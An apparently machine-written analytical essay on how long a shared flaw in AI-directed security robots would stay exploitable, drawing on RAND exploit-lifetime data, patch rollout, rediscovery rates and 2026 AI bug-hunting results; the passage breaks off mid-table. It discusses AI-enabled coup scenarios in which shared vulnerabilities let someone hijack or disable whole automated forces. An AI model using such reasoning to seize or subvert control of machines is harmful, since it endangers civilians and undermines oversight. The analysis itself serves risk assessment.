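# How long a shared flaw in automated security forces would stay usable: exploit lifetimes, patch speed and isolation

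## What the window consists of

An automated regime is a government that enforces its rule mainly through AI-directed machines rather than human soldiers, police and informers. Such a government would probably copy a few systems many thousands of times, and the copies would share their defects. An adversary who learned how to stop or misdirect one patrol robot would know how to do it to every robot of that model. "Adversary" here means a hostile state, a criminal group, a disaffected insider, or citizens trying to end the regime.

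The window is the period in which an adversary has a working exploit and can reach the machines, and enough of them still have the flaw to matter. Its length depends on how long the flaw stays secret, how fast the regime repairs it, and whether an outsider can reach the machines at all.

### The terms

A vulnerability is a defect that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes how two hackers in 2015 revealed software flaws in certain cars that let them take over the transmission, steering and brakes remotely while the cars were on the road. An exploit is the working code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as the code the hackers used to control the brakes. A patch, or fix, is a software change that removes the defect, like the update a phone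 installs overnight.

A zero-day is a vulnerability for which nobody has publicly released a fix, such as a flaw in an electronic door lock that only a burglar knows about. This definition comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of privately held exploits. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known of the defect. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, likewise classes a vulnerability as an n-day rather than a zero-day once a patch is out. An n-day remains dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix. *Cyber Autonomy* (2020), a study of automated defence, gives the example of the WannaCry ransomware attack, after which unpatched equipment in British NHS hospitals could not function. A regime may never publish the fixes for its own machines, so for those machines, whether it has a fix matters more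 than whether the fix is public.

An air gap is the physical separation of a network from every other network. A computer with no cable or radio link to anything outside its room is air-gapped.

A common-mode flaw is a single defect present in every machine that shares the same software, model or component, so they can all fail in the same way. In Scharre's best example, which involved no attacker, eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific crossed the international date line and all their onboard computer systems shut down, because testing had missed how the software would handle the line. He concludes that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to recur in all identical ones, so a military has to consider the damage the whole fleet could do. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) extends the point to robots controlled by identical AI systems,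 which a single attack could cause to fail simultaneously if they receive the same stimuli.

### From the first line of code to the last repair

A flaw's timeline has six events. A programmer writes the defect into the code, an adversary finds it, and the adversary gets an exploit to work. The regime or the public then finds the defect too, the regime releases a fix, and the fix reaches the machines, usually in batches, until every one has it. The order can vary. If the regime finds the defect before any adversary does, an outsider may only ever have an n-day to work with.

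Nobody benefits from the flaw in the years before the adversary discovers it, or in the weeks spent building an exploit. Building one is often quick. Ablon and Bogart found a median of 22 days from an exploitable vulnerability to a fully functioning exploit. The adversary's best period runs from the completion of the exploit until the regime learns of the flaw, because every machine is vulnerable and nobody is working on a repair.

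After the regime discovers the flaw, the machines stay vulnerable until a fix exists, but the regime can now disconnect them or take them off the streets. Doing so shuts out an adversary who wanted to control the machines, but partly achieves the goal of one who only wanted them gone.

Once the fix is out, the adversary can exploit a shrinking share of the force, and other attackers may target the same machines. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) cites an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş, which used records from 11 million computers and found that attacks on some flaws increased by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure.

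Timelines of this kind go back at least to 2000, when Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, in *Windows of Vulnerability*, distinguished the life of a flaw from the state of each machine that has it. In their model, a machine is hardened when its owner has installed all security corrections, vulnerable when at least one is missing, and compromised after a successful attack. Their case studies showed machines remaining vulnerable long after fixes were available. A hardened machine can still contain a zero-day, because there is no correction to install. According to Ablon and Bogart, attackers use zero-days because they need them against targets that keep up with their patches, while n-days suffice against everyone else. Adversaries of a regime that updates its robots promptly would therefore have to rely mostly on zero-days.

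These events are hard to date. *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, compares its own model with three earlier ones, which all start at the flaw's creation. Public records don't give that date because they list affected versions without dates. They also don't show when an organisation installed a fix. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, studied 3,758 flaws with evidence of real attacks. They could date the disclosure of 98% and found dated evidence of a patch for 15.7%. They could not find when the vendor was told about any of the flaws.

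Even the attack dates are imprecise. Most record when a catalogue listed the flaw. Of these dates, 1,041 fall on days when a catalogue's maintainers were working through a backlog, so those attacks had begun earlier, often by years.

The window opens when someone privately discovers the flaw and closes when the fix is installed across the force. Public records don't cover either event, which makes Ablon and Bogart's data especially valuable. RAND obtained rare access to the records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, over half of them still unknown to the public.

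### Four conditions at once

For an adversary to have a usable window, four things must be true at the same moment:

1. A flaw exists in the machines.
2. The adversary knows it and has a working exploit.
3. The adversary can reach the machines.
4. Enough machines are still unrepaired when the adversary needs them.

The conditions translate into dates. Let $E$ be the day the exploit works, $A$ and $B$ the first and last days on which the adversary can reach the machines, and $R$ the day on which the unrepaired share falls to the minimum the adversary needs. The length of the window is then

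$$W = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(B, R) - \max(E, A)\bigr).$$

The window opens at the later of $E$ and $A$ and closes at the earlier of $B$ and $R$. If it would close before it opens, there is no window. A window is useful only if the moment of need, such as an uprising or an invasion, falls inside it.

A flaw can last much longer than the window in which an adversary can use it. Suppose a regime has 10,000 patrol robots and the adversary needs more than half of them to be vulnerable. After a fix comes out, the number of unpatched robots halves every week, except for a few in storage that stay unpatched.

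| Date | Event | Can the adversary act? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2031 | A programmer writes the defect into the robots' shared software | No, nobody knows of it |
| 14 June 2034 | The adversary finds the defect | No, there is no exploit yet |
| 6 July 2034 | The exploit works on a test machine | No, the robots are out of reach |
| 1 February 2036 | A new supplier connection makes the robots reachable | Yes |
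| 10 February 2036 | The regime's testers find the defect | Yes, unless the regime withdraws the robots |
| 13 February 2036 | The regime releases a fix | Yes, against a shrinking share |
| 20 February 2036 | Half the robots have the fix | No, too few remain |
| 30 June 2036 | The last stored robots receive the fix | No |

The flaw exists for more than five years, from March 2031 to the end of June 2036, and the adversary holds a working exploit for almost two years, but the window lasts 19 days. An uprising in November 2035 would come too early, because the adversary could not yet reach the robots, and one in April 2036 would come too late. If the supplier connection had opened on 1 March 2036, there would have been no window.

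We can therefore infer little from a long lifetime alone. Ablon and Bogart's average of 6.9 years bears on only the second of the four conditions. The conditions are also not independent. A robot that accepts no remote connection is harder to attack, but someone may also have to install every fix in person, so isolation can delay both the start and the end of a window.

### A check on the ruler, or a danger to everyone

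*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, notes that even dictators need other people. Officials can refuse instructions and soldiers often refuse to help with coups; the report calls this reluctance "a crucial check on power". A ruler with obedient machines does not face this check. A common-mode flaw can be read as restoring part of it, since anyone who can halt all the machines can leave the ruler without enforcers. This is an inference from the report's argument, and a search found no author who defends it. The analogy is also loose, because a soldier who refuses an order has judged that order, whereas an exploit works for whoever holds it. In addition, a ruler who is unaware of the flaw has no reason to behave better because of it.

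Davidson and colleagues treat shared flaws as a route to a coup. If one AI project designs most of a country's military systems in a hurry and reuses the same software, a few common vulnerabilities may be enough to compromise most of the force. In their example, the president hacks the force, disables some of the machines and uses the rest to impose martial law. Scharre worries that an enemy could turn hacked weapons on friendly forces, and that an autonomous weapon engaging the wrong targets, including civilians, might continue until it ran out of ammunition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Cyber Operations* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, covers both the weaknesses of conventional weapons that autonomy makes worse and those found only in autonomous ones. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists hostile states among the likely attackers of military AI.

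The same flaw may give the two kinds of adversary different windows. Davidson and colleagues point out that small forces have carried out coups when nobody else intervened, as only ten soldiers did in Ghana in 1981. Someone who wants to seize power may therefore need only a small share of the machines, while people who want to stop a crackdown may have to disable nearly all of them. In the invented case, an adversary who needed a quarter of the robots would have 26 days, and one who needed nine-tenths would have 13. A plotter can also pick the day, which a popular movement often can't. But crashing a machine is generally easier than commanding it, which helps those trying to stop a crackdown. The net effect would depend on the system.

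### What an estimate has to go on

A search found no direct measurement of the window in an automated regime. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, and the scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups* assume AI far more capable than that of 2025. Every figure in the estimate therefore comes from other systems, mostly commercial software, and no single correction will fit them all. A regime's code might receive less outside scrutiny than a commercial product's, which would lengthen the life of a flaw, but a single owner can order every machine to update, which would shorten the repair.

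The estimate starts with how long an undisclosed flaw survives and how likely someone else is to find it in that time. It then considers how long a fix takes to reach every machine, followed by isolation, which attackers have sometimes overcome. The record of weapons, robots and surveillance systems helps test how well figures from commercial software apply to security forces. Flaws in trained AI models need separate treatment because it is unclear whether anyone can patch them the way a programmer patches code. An exploit's life after first use also needs its own figure, because using it may reveal it. The last step is to combine these numbers into a probability that the window is open on a given day.

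## How long an undisclosed flaw survives

The best evidence on how long a flaw stays secret is RAND's set of exploit records, which all come from one private group that Ablon and Bogart give the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so the collection is probably close to what a capable state would hold. BUSBY withheld 20 to 30 recent exploits as too sensitive to share. The remaining 207 were for software from 64 vendors, and just over half of them targeted Microsoft, Linux or Apple.

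### What the analysts counted

Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and notes to date each exploit. A flaw's "birth" is the day a BUSBY researcher found it and judged it worth exploiting. Its "death" is the day an outsider disclosed it publicly. The analysts searched the web and public flaw databases for 30 to 45 minutes per flaw to find its death. They counted any public mention as disclosure, even by someone who took the flaw for an ordinary bug, which shortens some recorded lifetimes. Other recorded lifetimes are too long because a vendor can fix a flaw without announcing it, or a rival group can find it and keep quiet, and the analysts would have recorded such a flaw as still secret.

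The lifetime ends at disclosure, so it excludes the time a vendor then needs to write a fix and owners need to install it. In a regime that publishes nothing, the relevant date is when its own engineers learn of the flaw, and the BUSBY records can't show when anything comparable happened.

By 1 March 2016, when the data end, outsiders had disclosed 75 of the 207 flaws, and 66 were still secret in software that someone maintained. The remainder were a mixture:

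- 21 that programmers had removed by accident while rewriting code
- 13 in products that nobody maintained any more
- 8 that BUSBY had disclosed itself
- 24 whose status the analysts couldn't establish

Ablon and Bogart left this mixture out of their survival analysis, along with 14 flaws that had no recorded discovery date. Of the remaining 127 flaws, 63 were no longer secret and 64 were still secret.

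### Flaws still secret when the data end

The 64 surviving flaws had each lasted at least until March 2016, but nobody knows how much longer they lasted. Leaving them out would seriously understate how long flaws last. The 63 flaws that died had lasted about 2.3 years on average (assuming each died in the middle of its year), but that average covers only flaws that died soon enough to be recorded in the study.

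Ablon and Bogart used Kaplan-Meier estimation, a standard method in medical research, which counts each surviving flaw for as long as the data cover it. The method calculates the share of flaws under observation that survive each short period, then multiplies these shares together. In the first year, 26 of the 127 flaws died and 5 were still alive when their data ended. That left 96 for the second year, in which 10 died and the data ended for 7. Counting each of those 7 for half the year gives 10 deaths among 92.5 flaws, or an 89% chance of survival. Multiplying this by the first year's 79% gives a 71% chance of surviving both years. The full method recalculates at every death instead of once a year.

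Kaplan-Meier can't supply a mean here. The mean lifetime is the area under the survival curve, and the curve never reaches zero because the longest-observed flaw was still secret. To extend the curve, Ablon and Bogart fitted an exponential model, which assumes that the death rate, or hazard, is the same at every age. With a hazard of $\lambda$ per year, the share of flaws surviving $t$ years and the mean lifetime are

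$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The estimate of $\lambda$ is the number of deaths divided by the total time under observation. RAND's yearly table implies about 434 flaw-years, so the 63 deaths give a rate of 0.145 per year, which corresponds to the published mean of 6.9 years. About 1.6 years of that mean come from survival beyond the tenth year, when only one of BUSBY's flaws was still under observation. The mean therefore depends a good deal on the assumption of a constant hazard.

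### From a mean to a yearly chance

At a hazard of 14.5% a year, 86.5% of flaws would survive one year, 75% two years and 48% five years. The first-year loss is 13.5%, slightly below the hazard, because the rate applies to a shrinking number of flaws. Measured survival differs from these figures, mainly at the start.

| Years since private discovery | Measured share still secret (95% interval) | Exponential model | Flaws left under observation |
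|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% (71–85%) | 86.5% | 96 |
| 2 | 71% (62–78%) | 75% | 79 |
| 3 | 63% (54–71%) | 65% | 62 |
| 5 | 50% (40–59%) | 48% | 34 |
| 7 | 42% (32–53%) | 36% | 17 |
| 9 | 33% (21–46%) | 27% | 3 |

The model predicts about 16 deaths in the first year, but there were 26. A quarter of the flaws are gone after 2.0 years in the model and after 1.51 years in the data. The medians are closer, at 4.8 years in the model and 5.07 in the data. A quarter of the flaws last longer than 9.6 years in the model and 9.5 in the data, but this close agreement is weak evidence that the model fits, because only three flaws were left at nine years and the measured figure depends on one death.

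Separate rates for the first year and later years fit the data better than a single rate. The hazard was about 0.23 in the first year and 0.115 afterwards, so a new flaw has a 21% chance of dying in its first year and roughly an 11% chance in each later year. Together, these rates reproduce the measured 50% survival at five years. An adversary whose flaw has lasted a year would then have better prospects than one who found a flaw last week, perhaps because easily found flaws die first. Ablon and Bogart consider the hazard roughly constant given the uncertainty in each year's figure, so some of the difference between the two rates may be chance.

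The study's summary mistakenly says that "any given exploit is likely to live between 5.39 and 8.84 years". That range is a 95% confidence interval for the mean lifetime, according to a footnote in the body of the study. The arithmetic confirms this, since the interval for the hazard runs from 0.113 to 0.186, and dividing one by each end gives 8.8 and 5.4 years. Under the exponential model, only about 18% of flaws have lifetimes in that range. A range that covers 95% of individual flaws would run from about two months to 25 years.

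Knowing the kind of flaw probably wouldn't help an assessor narrow that range by much. Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, platforms, open and closed source code, and classes of exploit, and found no statistically significant difference in lifetime. Exploits that work remotely, without prior access to the machine, had a mean life of 5.1 years, against 7.6 for those that need such access. This difference would matter for robots on a street, but the intervals overlap heavily. Severity isn't a reliable guide either. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025), a study of how long publicly catalogued flaws last in source code, reports that its findings contradict earlier work on Android in which the more severe flaws lived longer.

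### Abandoned machines and accidental repairs

Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "living" if it is secret and the software is still maintained, so defenders are probably looking for it. An "immortal" flaw will never be repaired because the vendor has stopped issuing updates for the product. Such a flaw may have been easy to find, but support ended before anyone found it.

Flaws in software that is no longer supported could be the most important category for an automated regime. A patrol robot whose supplier has gone bankrupt, or has stopped dealing with the government, keeps every flaw it had on the day support ended, unless the regime takes over the code or withdraws the robot. The regime's engineers might learn of a flaw and still be unable to fix it. RAND's survival figures don't apply to such machines, because they exclude the 13 "immortal" flaws, which have no expected end date.

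A "code refactor" flaw is one that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for some other reason, without anyone recognising it as a security problem. Machines that run an older version still have it. Ablon and Bogart give the example of code shared by network devices, which programmers rewrote in 2010. Two years later the security company Rapid7 examined the old code and showed that it was vulnerable, and many Linksys routers around the world were still running it. A regime with several generations of robot in service would have the same problem if it updated only the newest.

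The 6.9-year figure measures only how long a flaw escapes disclosure, because the survival analysis excludes the 21 flaws removed by code refactoring. The Intercept (2017) instead reported that the period ends either when someone discloses the flaw to the vendor or when an upgrade unwittingly removes it. Because of such upgrades, an exploit works for less than 6.9 years against a target that keeps updating.

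It is unclear how much accidental removal shortens an exploit's life. In BUSBY's records, disclosures by outsiders outnumber accidental removals by 75 to 21. Yet exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits die through changes to the code, and that independent rediscovery is less common. If they are right, accidental removal happens at least as often as disclosure. Adding a hazard of 0.145 a year for accidental removal, equal to the existing one, would double the total to 0.29 and cut the mean lifetime to about 3.4 years. The mean would be nearer to this figure for a regime that constantly rewrites its software, and nearer to RAND's for one that certifies a version and leaves it unchanged for a decade.

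### Age in the code is not time left

Other studies measure how old flaws are when someone fixes or reports them. They use the source code's history to find when a programmer introduced the flaw, and they measure its age from that date, which is often long before any adversary knew of it.

Their results vary with the software and the method. Li and Paxson's large 2017 study, which *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) uses as a benchmark for automated testing, found a median lifespan of 438 days for security bugs, calculated by taking the median for each project and then the median of those. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) traced 549 Android flaws back to the lines of code responsible and estimated their mean age at between 883 and 1,350 days. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, put the figure at about four years in its *2020 State of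 the Octoverse* (2021). GitHub says this estimate "likely skews long" because security notices often list every version up to the repaired one as affected, and it counted from the earliest version listed.

An adversary can't tell from these ages how much longer a flaw will stay secret. In the invented case of the patrol robots, the regime's testers found the defect in February 2036. A code-history study would record its age as almost five years, but the adversary had known about it for only 20 months. If the adversary had found it in January 2036, the recorded age would be the same, but the secret would have lasted only a few weeks.

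Subtracting a flaw's age from the average age at which flaws are reported doesn't give a reliable estimate of its remaining life either. If flaws in some product are four years old on average when someone reports them, an adversary's three-year-old flaw doesn't necessarily have one year left. The four-year average includes flaws that people reported within weeks, which are no guide to one that has already escaped notice for three years, and it leaves out every flaw that nobody has found yet. If the hazard really is constant, age makes no difference to a flaw's expected remaining life, which is 6.9 years both for a new flaw and for one that has already survived five years.

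The two ways of measuring a flaw's lifetime are easy to confuse, as GitHub's report shows. GitHub notes that its analysis differs from RAND's, but still cites RAND's five years as a sign that four years before detection is not unheard of. RAND's five years are counted from when BUSBY found the flaw, which may already have been in the code for years.

*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption software, distinguishes how long a flaw is in the source code from how long someone could exploit it. A flaw becomes exploitable only when the maker releases the flawed version, and it remains exploitable on each machine until the owner installs the patch. No one can exploit a defect in a robot's next software version until the regime deploys that version.

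### Building an exploit, or buying a flaw

The median time to build an exploit was 22 days across the 159 BUSBY exploits with usable dates. Almost a third took a week or less, and 71% took no more than 31 days. One in ten took longer than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. Reliability problems delayed the two slowest, one of which kept working in the laboratory but not in the field. Some of the long build times include months without work, because researchers often put a difficult flaw aside and returned to it later.

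Three weeks is a small part of a lifetime of several years, but an exploit for a regime's robots would probably take longer to develop. BUSBY's specialists often reused components from earlier work on the same platform, and anyone could obtain most of the software they studied. An outsider would first need a robot, or at least its code, and somewhere to test. The 22 days also exclude the time spent finding the flaw, which exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart is about a month on average, and the time spent on searches that found nothing.

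Some adversaries would buy a flaw instead, and RAND's figure for bought flaws is much lower, at 1.4 years, but it rests on only seven cases. BUSBY bought nine flaws from outside researchers; two disappeared in code rewrites, and the other seven lasted an average of 521 days. This figure should not be compared with 6.9 years, because it averages only completed lifetimes. The comparable figure for BUSBY's own flaws is the 2.3 years given earlier. Five of the bought flaws also date from 2014 or later, so they could not have lasted much more than two years by March 2016.

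Even so, all seven bought flaws had died, compared with half of BUSBY's own. Bought flaws probably do have shorter lives, and one plausible reason is that other people also know about them. One exploit team complained to Ablon and Bogart about brokers who resold its work to several customers. This would disadvantage criminals or an opposition group that had to buy flaws, and favour a state with its own researchers or an insider who knows the code.

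### One supplier, ten years ago

Ablon and Bogart warn that their results apply only to similar collections. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, calls the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic. He also points out that it does not cover theft, which had just exposed hacking tools from American intelligence agencies. Theft can suddenly expose even a flaw that was hard to find, and the 14.5% figure does not account for this.

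The sharpest disagreement comes from Logan Brown, the head of the exploit seller Exodus Intelligence. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he put the average life of an undisclosed flaw at about one year, with a minimum of one month and a maximum of three years. If the average were one year and the hazard rate constant, 37% of flaws would survive one year, 14% two years and fewer than 1% five years.

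Brown's maximum can't be right for BUSBY, which had 62 flaws still secret and under observation after three years. His average may be right for Exodus, which announced in 2016 that it would disclose flaws 90 days after notifying the vendor. That policy would shorten the lives of the flaws it held. A seller may also remember mainly the exploits that have died, and BUSBY's dead exploits had lasted only 2.3 years on average. But Brown also said that patching and disclosure had become much more common over the previous five years or so, and that reason is harder to dismiss.

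BUSBY's records don't show whether exploit lifetimes were already falling. Ablon and Bogart contradict themselves: they write in the summary that outsiders found flaws faster after 2008, but in the analysis that a number of exploits from 2008 onwards lived longer. They don't account for flaws still secret when the data end in either place. The recent exploits that BUSBY withheld would have been the most useful for detecting a trend.

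### The figure to start from

For a newly found flaw in maintained software, the measured survival curve is a better starting point than the mean lifetime of 6.9 years. On that curve, 79% of flaws are still secret after one year, 71% after two and 50% after five. The mean doesn't show the heavy losses in the first year, and it depends on decades that nobody observed. If the adversary has already held the flaw for a year, it is more appropriate to assume an 11% chance of losing it in each following year.

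Brown's one-year average is a reasonable low estimate, and the 3.4-year mean suits a force whose code changes constantly. For machines that nobody maintains, the assessor should assume that the flaw will last as long as the machine is in use. The curve reflects human searches for flaws up to March 2016, before anyone used AI models for this on a large scale. Where the regime or its suppliers now use AI this way, the assessor should treat the curve as optimistic for the adversary.

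## How likely others are to find the same flaw

Most of the deaths in RAND's survival curve were presumably rediscoveries, in which someone else independently found the same flaw. The rediscovery rate is the share of secretly held flaws that others find in a given period.

The effect of a second discovery depends on who makes it. If one of the regime's own testers finds the flaw, or a researcher who reports it to the supplier, a repair follows. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep quiet, so the first holder would lose nothing immediately. But the second holder may use the flaw carelessly or sell it, and the first cannot know that a second exists. In *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study of duplicate bug reports, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note that each extra finder makes the maker more likely to hear of the flaw. They also cite Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL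 that had existed for three years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. Such coincidences suggest that searches are not fully independent, perhaps because a new tool or concern leads many people to examine the same code.

### Two studies, two kinds of flaw

Ablon and Bogart checked which of BUSBY's secret flaws outsiders had disclosed. They divided the 14 years of data into equal intervals and calculated the overlap in each. The median was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the overlap was 40%.

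Herr and colleagues started with flaws that someone had already reported. They collected more than 2,600 from Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and found that two different parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the study had rates about three points higher for Chrome and Firefox. It relied on labels in Chrome's bug database, which marked as duplicates many reports from Google's automated testing system and repeat reports by the same person. The study also cites a 2005 paper by Andy Ozment, who counted Microsoft security bulletins that credited more than one finder and got a rate of just under 8%.

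The 12.7% is not a yearly rate, because a second finder usually has only weeks or months to report a flaw before the maker fixes it. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month after the original report. If the same flaws had stayed unfixed for a full year, many more people might have found them.

The two samples also differ in how easy the flaws are to find. Suppose a searcher has a chance $p$ of finding a given flaw, and that $p$ varies from flaw to flaw. Of the flaws that one searcher finds, the share that a second, equally able searcher also finds is on average

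$$\frac{\overline{p^2}}{\bar p} = \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}.$$

The more the flaws vary in difficulty, the further the share of one searcher's finds that another searcher also finds rises above the average chance $\bar p$. An invented program might have 100 easy flaws, each of which a searcher has a 50% chance of finding, and 900 hard flaws, each with a 1% chance. The average chance is 5.9%. Each searcher finds about 59 flaws, 50 of them easy, and the other searcher also finds about 25 of the 59, or 43%. But the second searcher still has only a 1% chance of finding any particular hard flaw.

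Most reported flaws are easy to find, so a study of bug reports should show more overlap than a study of a private stockpile. Herr and colleagues add that capable groups may be looking for different kinds of flaws. An intelligence agency can combine several awkward flaws into a working exploit, while a weaker group waits for one it can use immediately.

Both rediscovery figures, like RAND's lifetimes, miss any find that its finder keeps secret. Jason Healey of Columbia University raised this objection to RAND's figure in The Intercept, because critics of government stockpiles worry mainly about secret finds by other states and criminals. The only evidence on such finds in these studies is a small case in *Taking Stock*. Attackers had already been using one of five serious flaws in a set of leaked US National Security Agency tools before the leak. Herr and colleagues warn against making much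 of that 20%, because nobody knows what fraction of the agency's stock leaked.

### Why RAND's yearly figure is so low

RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.76% seems to contradict its mean flaw lifetime of 6.9 years, which implies a 14.5% yearly chance of losing a flaw. If that chance were 5.76%, the mean lifetime would be about 17 years, and about 25 flaws would have been lost during the 434 flaw-years of observation, rather than 63.

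Much of the gap probably comes from using a median, which can be far below the average when most losses fall in a few years. Suppose a group holds 100 flaws at the start of each of five years and loses 2, 4, 6, 20 and 40 of them. The median loss is 6%, while the average is 14.4%. The effect should be stronger over short intervals, where a few more or fewer losses change the rate a lot. A hazard of 14.5% a year implies a loss of about 3.5% in 90 days, four times RAND's median of 0.87%. The survival analysis also left out 80 flaws, including those in abandoned products, and any of these that stayed in the overlap calculation would have lowered its result.

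The 40% understates the chance that a flaw becomes public within 14 years, because BUSBY found many of its flaws late in the period and they had little time to surface. On the survival curve, half of all flaws are public after five years.

The 5.76% describes what a large stockpile loses in a typical year, not the risk to one flaw, but people often misdescribe it. For example, a 2026 preprint led by the American standards agency NIST gives 5.7% as the share of privately held zero-days that others rediscover "each year". This preprint is a different *SoK* from the survey of automated repair cited earlier.

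### Sparse or dense

Rediscovery matters less to an adversary who can easily find another flaw. If a program has only a few flaws, each repair removes a noticeable share of them and an adversary who loses one may find no replacement, but if it has thousands, a repair barely changes the total. In slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues for the 2017 Black Hat security conference, Ablon gave two possible explanations for RAND's finding that flaws last a long time and are rarely rediscovered. Flaws may be so numerous that disclosing one gives only modest protection, or they may be hard to find.

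The density of flaws also affects how an adversary would prepare. Someone who holds three flaws, each with a 50% chance of lasting five years, has an 87.5% chance that at least one will last that long if their lifetimes are independent. They often won't be, because one thorough search of the code could lead to all three being fixed.

Overlap between searches can help settle the question. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

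$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If two teams each find 50 flaws in a program and 25 are the same, the program probably has about 100 flaws. If only one is the same, the estimate is 2,500. The method underestimates the total when some flaws are much easier to find than others, because both teams find the easy ones. For the invented program with 1,000 flaws, it gives an estimate of about 139. A large overlap can therefore mean that there are few easy flaws, while hundreds of hard ones remain.

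The other test is whether years of searching reduce the number of new flaws found, and the evidence conflicts. The NIST-led *SoK* cites one study that found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software, and another that found a decline in flaws in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. Depletion is hard to detect in most products because programmers keep adding new code with new flaws. A regime that froze its robots' software and searched it repeatedly would have a better chance of depleting the flaws than a company that releases a new version every month.

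### What AI searches found in 2026

The best-known example of a flaw that everyone missed has since come from OpenBSD, where those audits seemed to be working. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old defect in the OpenBSD code that keeps track of missing pieces of network traffic. The code failed to reject one kind of invalid range. An adversary who had found the defect in 2006 could have kept it for two decades. One case doesn't establish a rate, but the NIST-led *SoK* found a similar pattern across public records. In 2026, reports of severe flaws at least a decade old in widely used code became several times more frequent, and the total number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled.

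Firefox shows how quickly such a search can go through a single product. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla credited Mythos with 271 of the bugs fixed for Firefox 150 and rated 180 of those as high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. The chance that someone with a secret Firefox flaw lost it that month depends on how many flaws the browser had. If each flaw was equally likely to be fixed, the chance was about 42% with 1,000 flaws and 4% with 10,000.

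Many people now use language models to search for flaws. Walton (2026), in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes the maintainer Jeremy Stanley on the "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers who use these models. The *SoK* preprint concludes that AI agents could find, confirm and patch real flaws without human help by October 2025, and that within months models anyone can download could also find and confirm them. Both a regime and its opponents could therefore search for flaws, though not necessarily equally well.

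### What Anthropic means by "duplicate"

Anthropic (2026) publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Each entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check later that the company has not altered the details. On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 629.

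Patrick Garrity, who follows the ledger for the security company VulnCheck, counted 1,654 entries marked as duplicates. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divides this by Anthropic's 37,966 unreviewed candidates and gets 4.4%. Dividing by 7,349 instead gives 22.5%, but that may not be a reliable rediscovery rate. Garrity thinks the duplicates confirm his earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them.

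The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that Anthropic later recognised as the same bug as another of its own findings. If someone else already knew of a flaw, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn, so the duplicate count doesn't measure how often outsiders find the same flaws. VulnCheck's table shows duplicates rising from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, a slightly different total from the one in its text. Anthropic attributes the rise to relabelling, after it noticed that many reported findings repeated others.

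The 22.5% figure shows that one company's models often find the same flaw more than once. This matters if a regime and an adversary use the same model, although some of the repeats may be a single flaw that causes several crashes.

The evidence of overlap with outsiders is better, but there is little of it. In September VulnCheck found 18 published entries where a patch had come out before Anthropic reported the flaw. In June it had noted that the security company AISLE found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. The 419 withdrawn entries can't supply a rate either, because they mix flaws that others already knew about with mistaken reports and entries that Anthropic edited and relisted.

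### Tests with a known answer

Three groups of researchers have tested overlap more directly, by checking whether AI models find flaws that somebody else has found.

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 12 core components of Windows. Each model worked in a sealed pair of virtual machines, without source code or hints about where to look, and had to produce an input that crashed the system. An automated judge replayed every crash and counted two reports as the same flaw if one minimal fix would stop both. The models found only 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft later fixed in these components. But across all experiments, the models found more than 200 flaws, including 146 that still crashed a Windows version released nine months later.

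*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 flaws that AISLE's system had already found. Its authors work for AISLE, which sells such searches. They gave each model the source code, told it which one to seven files to examine, and ran it four times. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) used a similar design for six of the flaws linked to Mythos, including the one in OpenBSD. It gave three models three attempts at each flaw, with at most 15 minutes for each stage.

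| Test | Help the models had | Earlier flaws | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | None | 228 | 58 (25%) |
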